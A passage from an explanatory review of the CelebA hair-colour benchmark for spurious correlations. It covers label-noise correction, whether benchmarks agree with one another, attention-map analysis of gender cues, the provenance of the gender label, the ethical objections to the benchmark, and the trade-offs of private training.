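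Inferring groups from a model's mistakes can give extra weight to images with wrong hair labels. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), Stromberg and colleagues explain that a model that resists label noise does not solve this, because its right answer for a mislabelled image disagrees with the label and so still counts as a mistake.

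Their remedy is to clean the labels before training by giving each image the most common label among the images with the most similar internal features. This works well when the features separate the classes. But if a standard network places a blond man among non-blond men, this step would replace his correct label with a wrong one.

### Whether benchmarks agree

A method that scores well on CelebA should also do well on other tests of spurious correlation, if they all measure the same ability. Bell and colleagues checked this using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for many methods. Scores on CelebA and Waterbirds were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a test of object recognition in varied settings. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

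Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they define

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group}\mid\text{standard model})}.$$

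A high $K$ means giving small groups more weight helps a lot, so the spurious correlation causes much of the task's difficulty. The table compares CelebA with Waterbirds and two benchmarks that did poorly: MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition against different backgrounds. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

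| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | ImageNetBG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $K$ | 2.39 | 1.32 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Spread between groups, standard training | 23.6 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 0.7 |
| Spread of worst-group scores between methods | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Agreement with similar benchmarks | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

CelebA meets all three criteria and has the highest $K$ of any benchmark in the study. The spread between methods is about five times the standard error from 180 photographs, so the test can separate good methods from poor ones. The evidence on agreement is weaker, because no other benchmark is close to CelebA. The nearest is the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, which has a $K$ of 1.35.

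The best methods on CelebA have worst-group accuracies too close to rank. Bell and colleagues list 87.8% for retraining the last layer on balanced data, 87.4% for a class-balanced loss and 87.2% for group DRO, and the difference between the highest and lowest amounts to one photograph.

### Whether a good score means that the model ignores gender

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, look inside the classifier with attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence an answer. They scale each map so that its values add up to one, and measure the overlap between two maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ as

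$$\frac{\sum_{ij}(M_1)_{ij}(M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}\left(\frac{(M_1)_{ij}+(M_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^{2}}.$$

The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. Among CelebA's other attributes, the overlap with the map for "Male" ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick. It was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair, although the two attributes are about equally correlated with gender.

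Serianni and colleagues then changed the training set to weaken or strengthen the correlation between each hair attribute and gender. The overlap for wavy hair rose and fell with the correlation, but for blond hair it stayed the same. They suggest that some unlabelled feature connects blond hair with gender, and that rebalancing the data might therefore not work well. Earlier researchers had pointed to hair length and the amount of visible hair as hidden biases in CelebA. Either could cause errors on blond men even in a model that does not use gender.

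Rebalancing raises accuracy on blond men, to 89% in Kulynych and colleagues' tuned models, so the prediction looks too pessimistic about the score. The two results are compatible, because a model can change how much evidence it requires to answer "blond" without using different parts of the image. Attention maps also show only which parts of the image a model uses. Serianni and colleagues found a high overlap of 0.86 between the maps for eyeglasses and gender, and traced it to separate features in the same part of the face. The constant overlap for blond hair could have a similar cause.

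A classifier with a high score can also fail on smaller subgroups within the four groups. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) identifies blond women playing sports as another subgroup on which a CelebA classifier performs poorly.

### What the gender label records

The "Male" label records how annotators perceived people, and Serianni and colleagues point out that nobody outside the project knows what standard the annotators used. It is also a little unclear who the annotators were, since MMLAB mentions a professional labelling company, while Lokhande and colleagues describe a group of paid adult participants.

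These limits matter more for claims about fairness to men and women than for tests of whether a classifier uses visible cues. In a fairness claim, anyone whose appearance the annotators misread counts towards the wrong group. The tests are less affected because the classifier, like the annotators, has only the photograph.

Bell and colleagues argue that CelebA's association between hair colour and a binary gender label reinforces ideas that can harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They consider this reason enough to stop using CelebA as a benchmark, even though it meets their statistical criteria.

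### Celebrities, hair colour and real harm

CelebA contains only celebrities, and many of the photographs are probably professional or from public events, with good lighting, styled hair and make-up. The blond men in the test set may be only a few dozen individuals. A score of 85% therefore does not predict accuracy on blond men in passport photographs or security footage, where hair may be harder to see and the groups may appear in different proportions.

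The hair-colour test is useful as a stand-in for tasks where errors do harm mainly if it resembles them. It resembles the chest X-ray problem that Sohoni and colleagues describe, because in both a visible cue usually accompanies the correct answer and the model fails on the few cases without it. But missing a collapsed lung is far more serious than raising a false alarm, and the hair-colour test treats the two kinds of error alike.

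Other kinds of unfairness have little to do with spurious correlation. For example, image classifiers recognise household objects less accurately in photographs from non-Western regions. Bell and colleagues found a low $K$ for Dollar Street, a dataset of such photographs, and question whether methods designed for spurious correlations would help there. They chose three methods based on other benchmarks, and the three scored within 0.6 points of each other on Dollar Street.

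### The case for keeping the test

Serianni and colleagues acknowledge the problems with the gender label but use it, as earlier researchers did, because they aim to develop ways of measuring bias. CelebA suits that purpose because standard training reliably fails on it by a wide margin. Every image has a gender label, so researchers can withhold the labels from a training method and still use them for scoring. The data is free for non-commercial research, the split is fixed, and results go back to 2019. Wrong test labels affect all models on the same images, so they distort comparisons between models less than individual scores.

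This defence works for large differences between methods, such as the 29% for DP-SGD and 85% with importance sampling that Kulynych and colleagues report. It does not resolve the ethical objection, since researchers could compare methods on images without people. Bell and colleagues built one such test, Citybirds, by pasting birds onto urban and rural backgrounds. Citybirds also meets their three criteria, with a spread of 11.0 points between methods.

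CelebA's larger size, however, is an advantage for private training. Citybirds, like Waterbirds, has about 4,800 training images. By the earlier rule of thumb, training on Citybirds with the same batch size, noise and number of steps would give an epsilon about 34 times as large as on CelebA.
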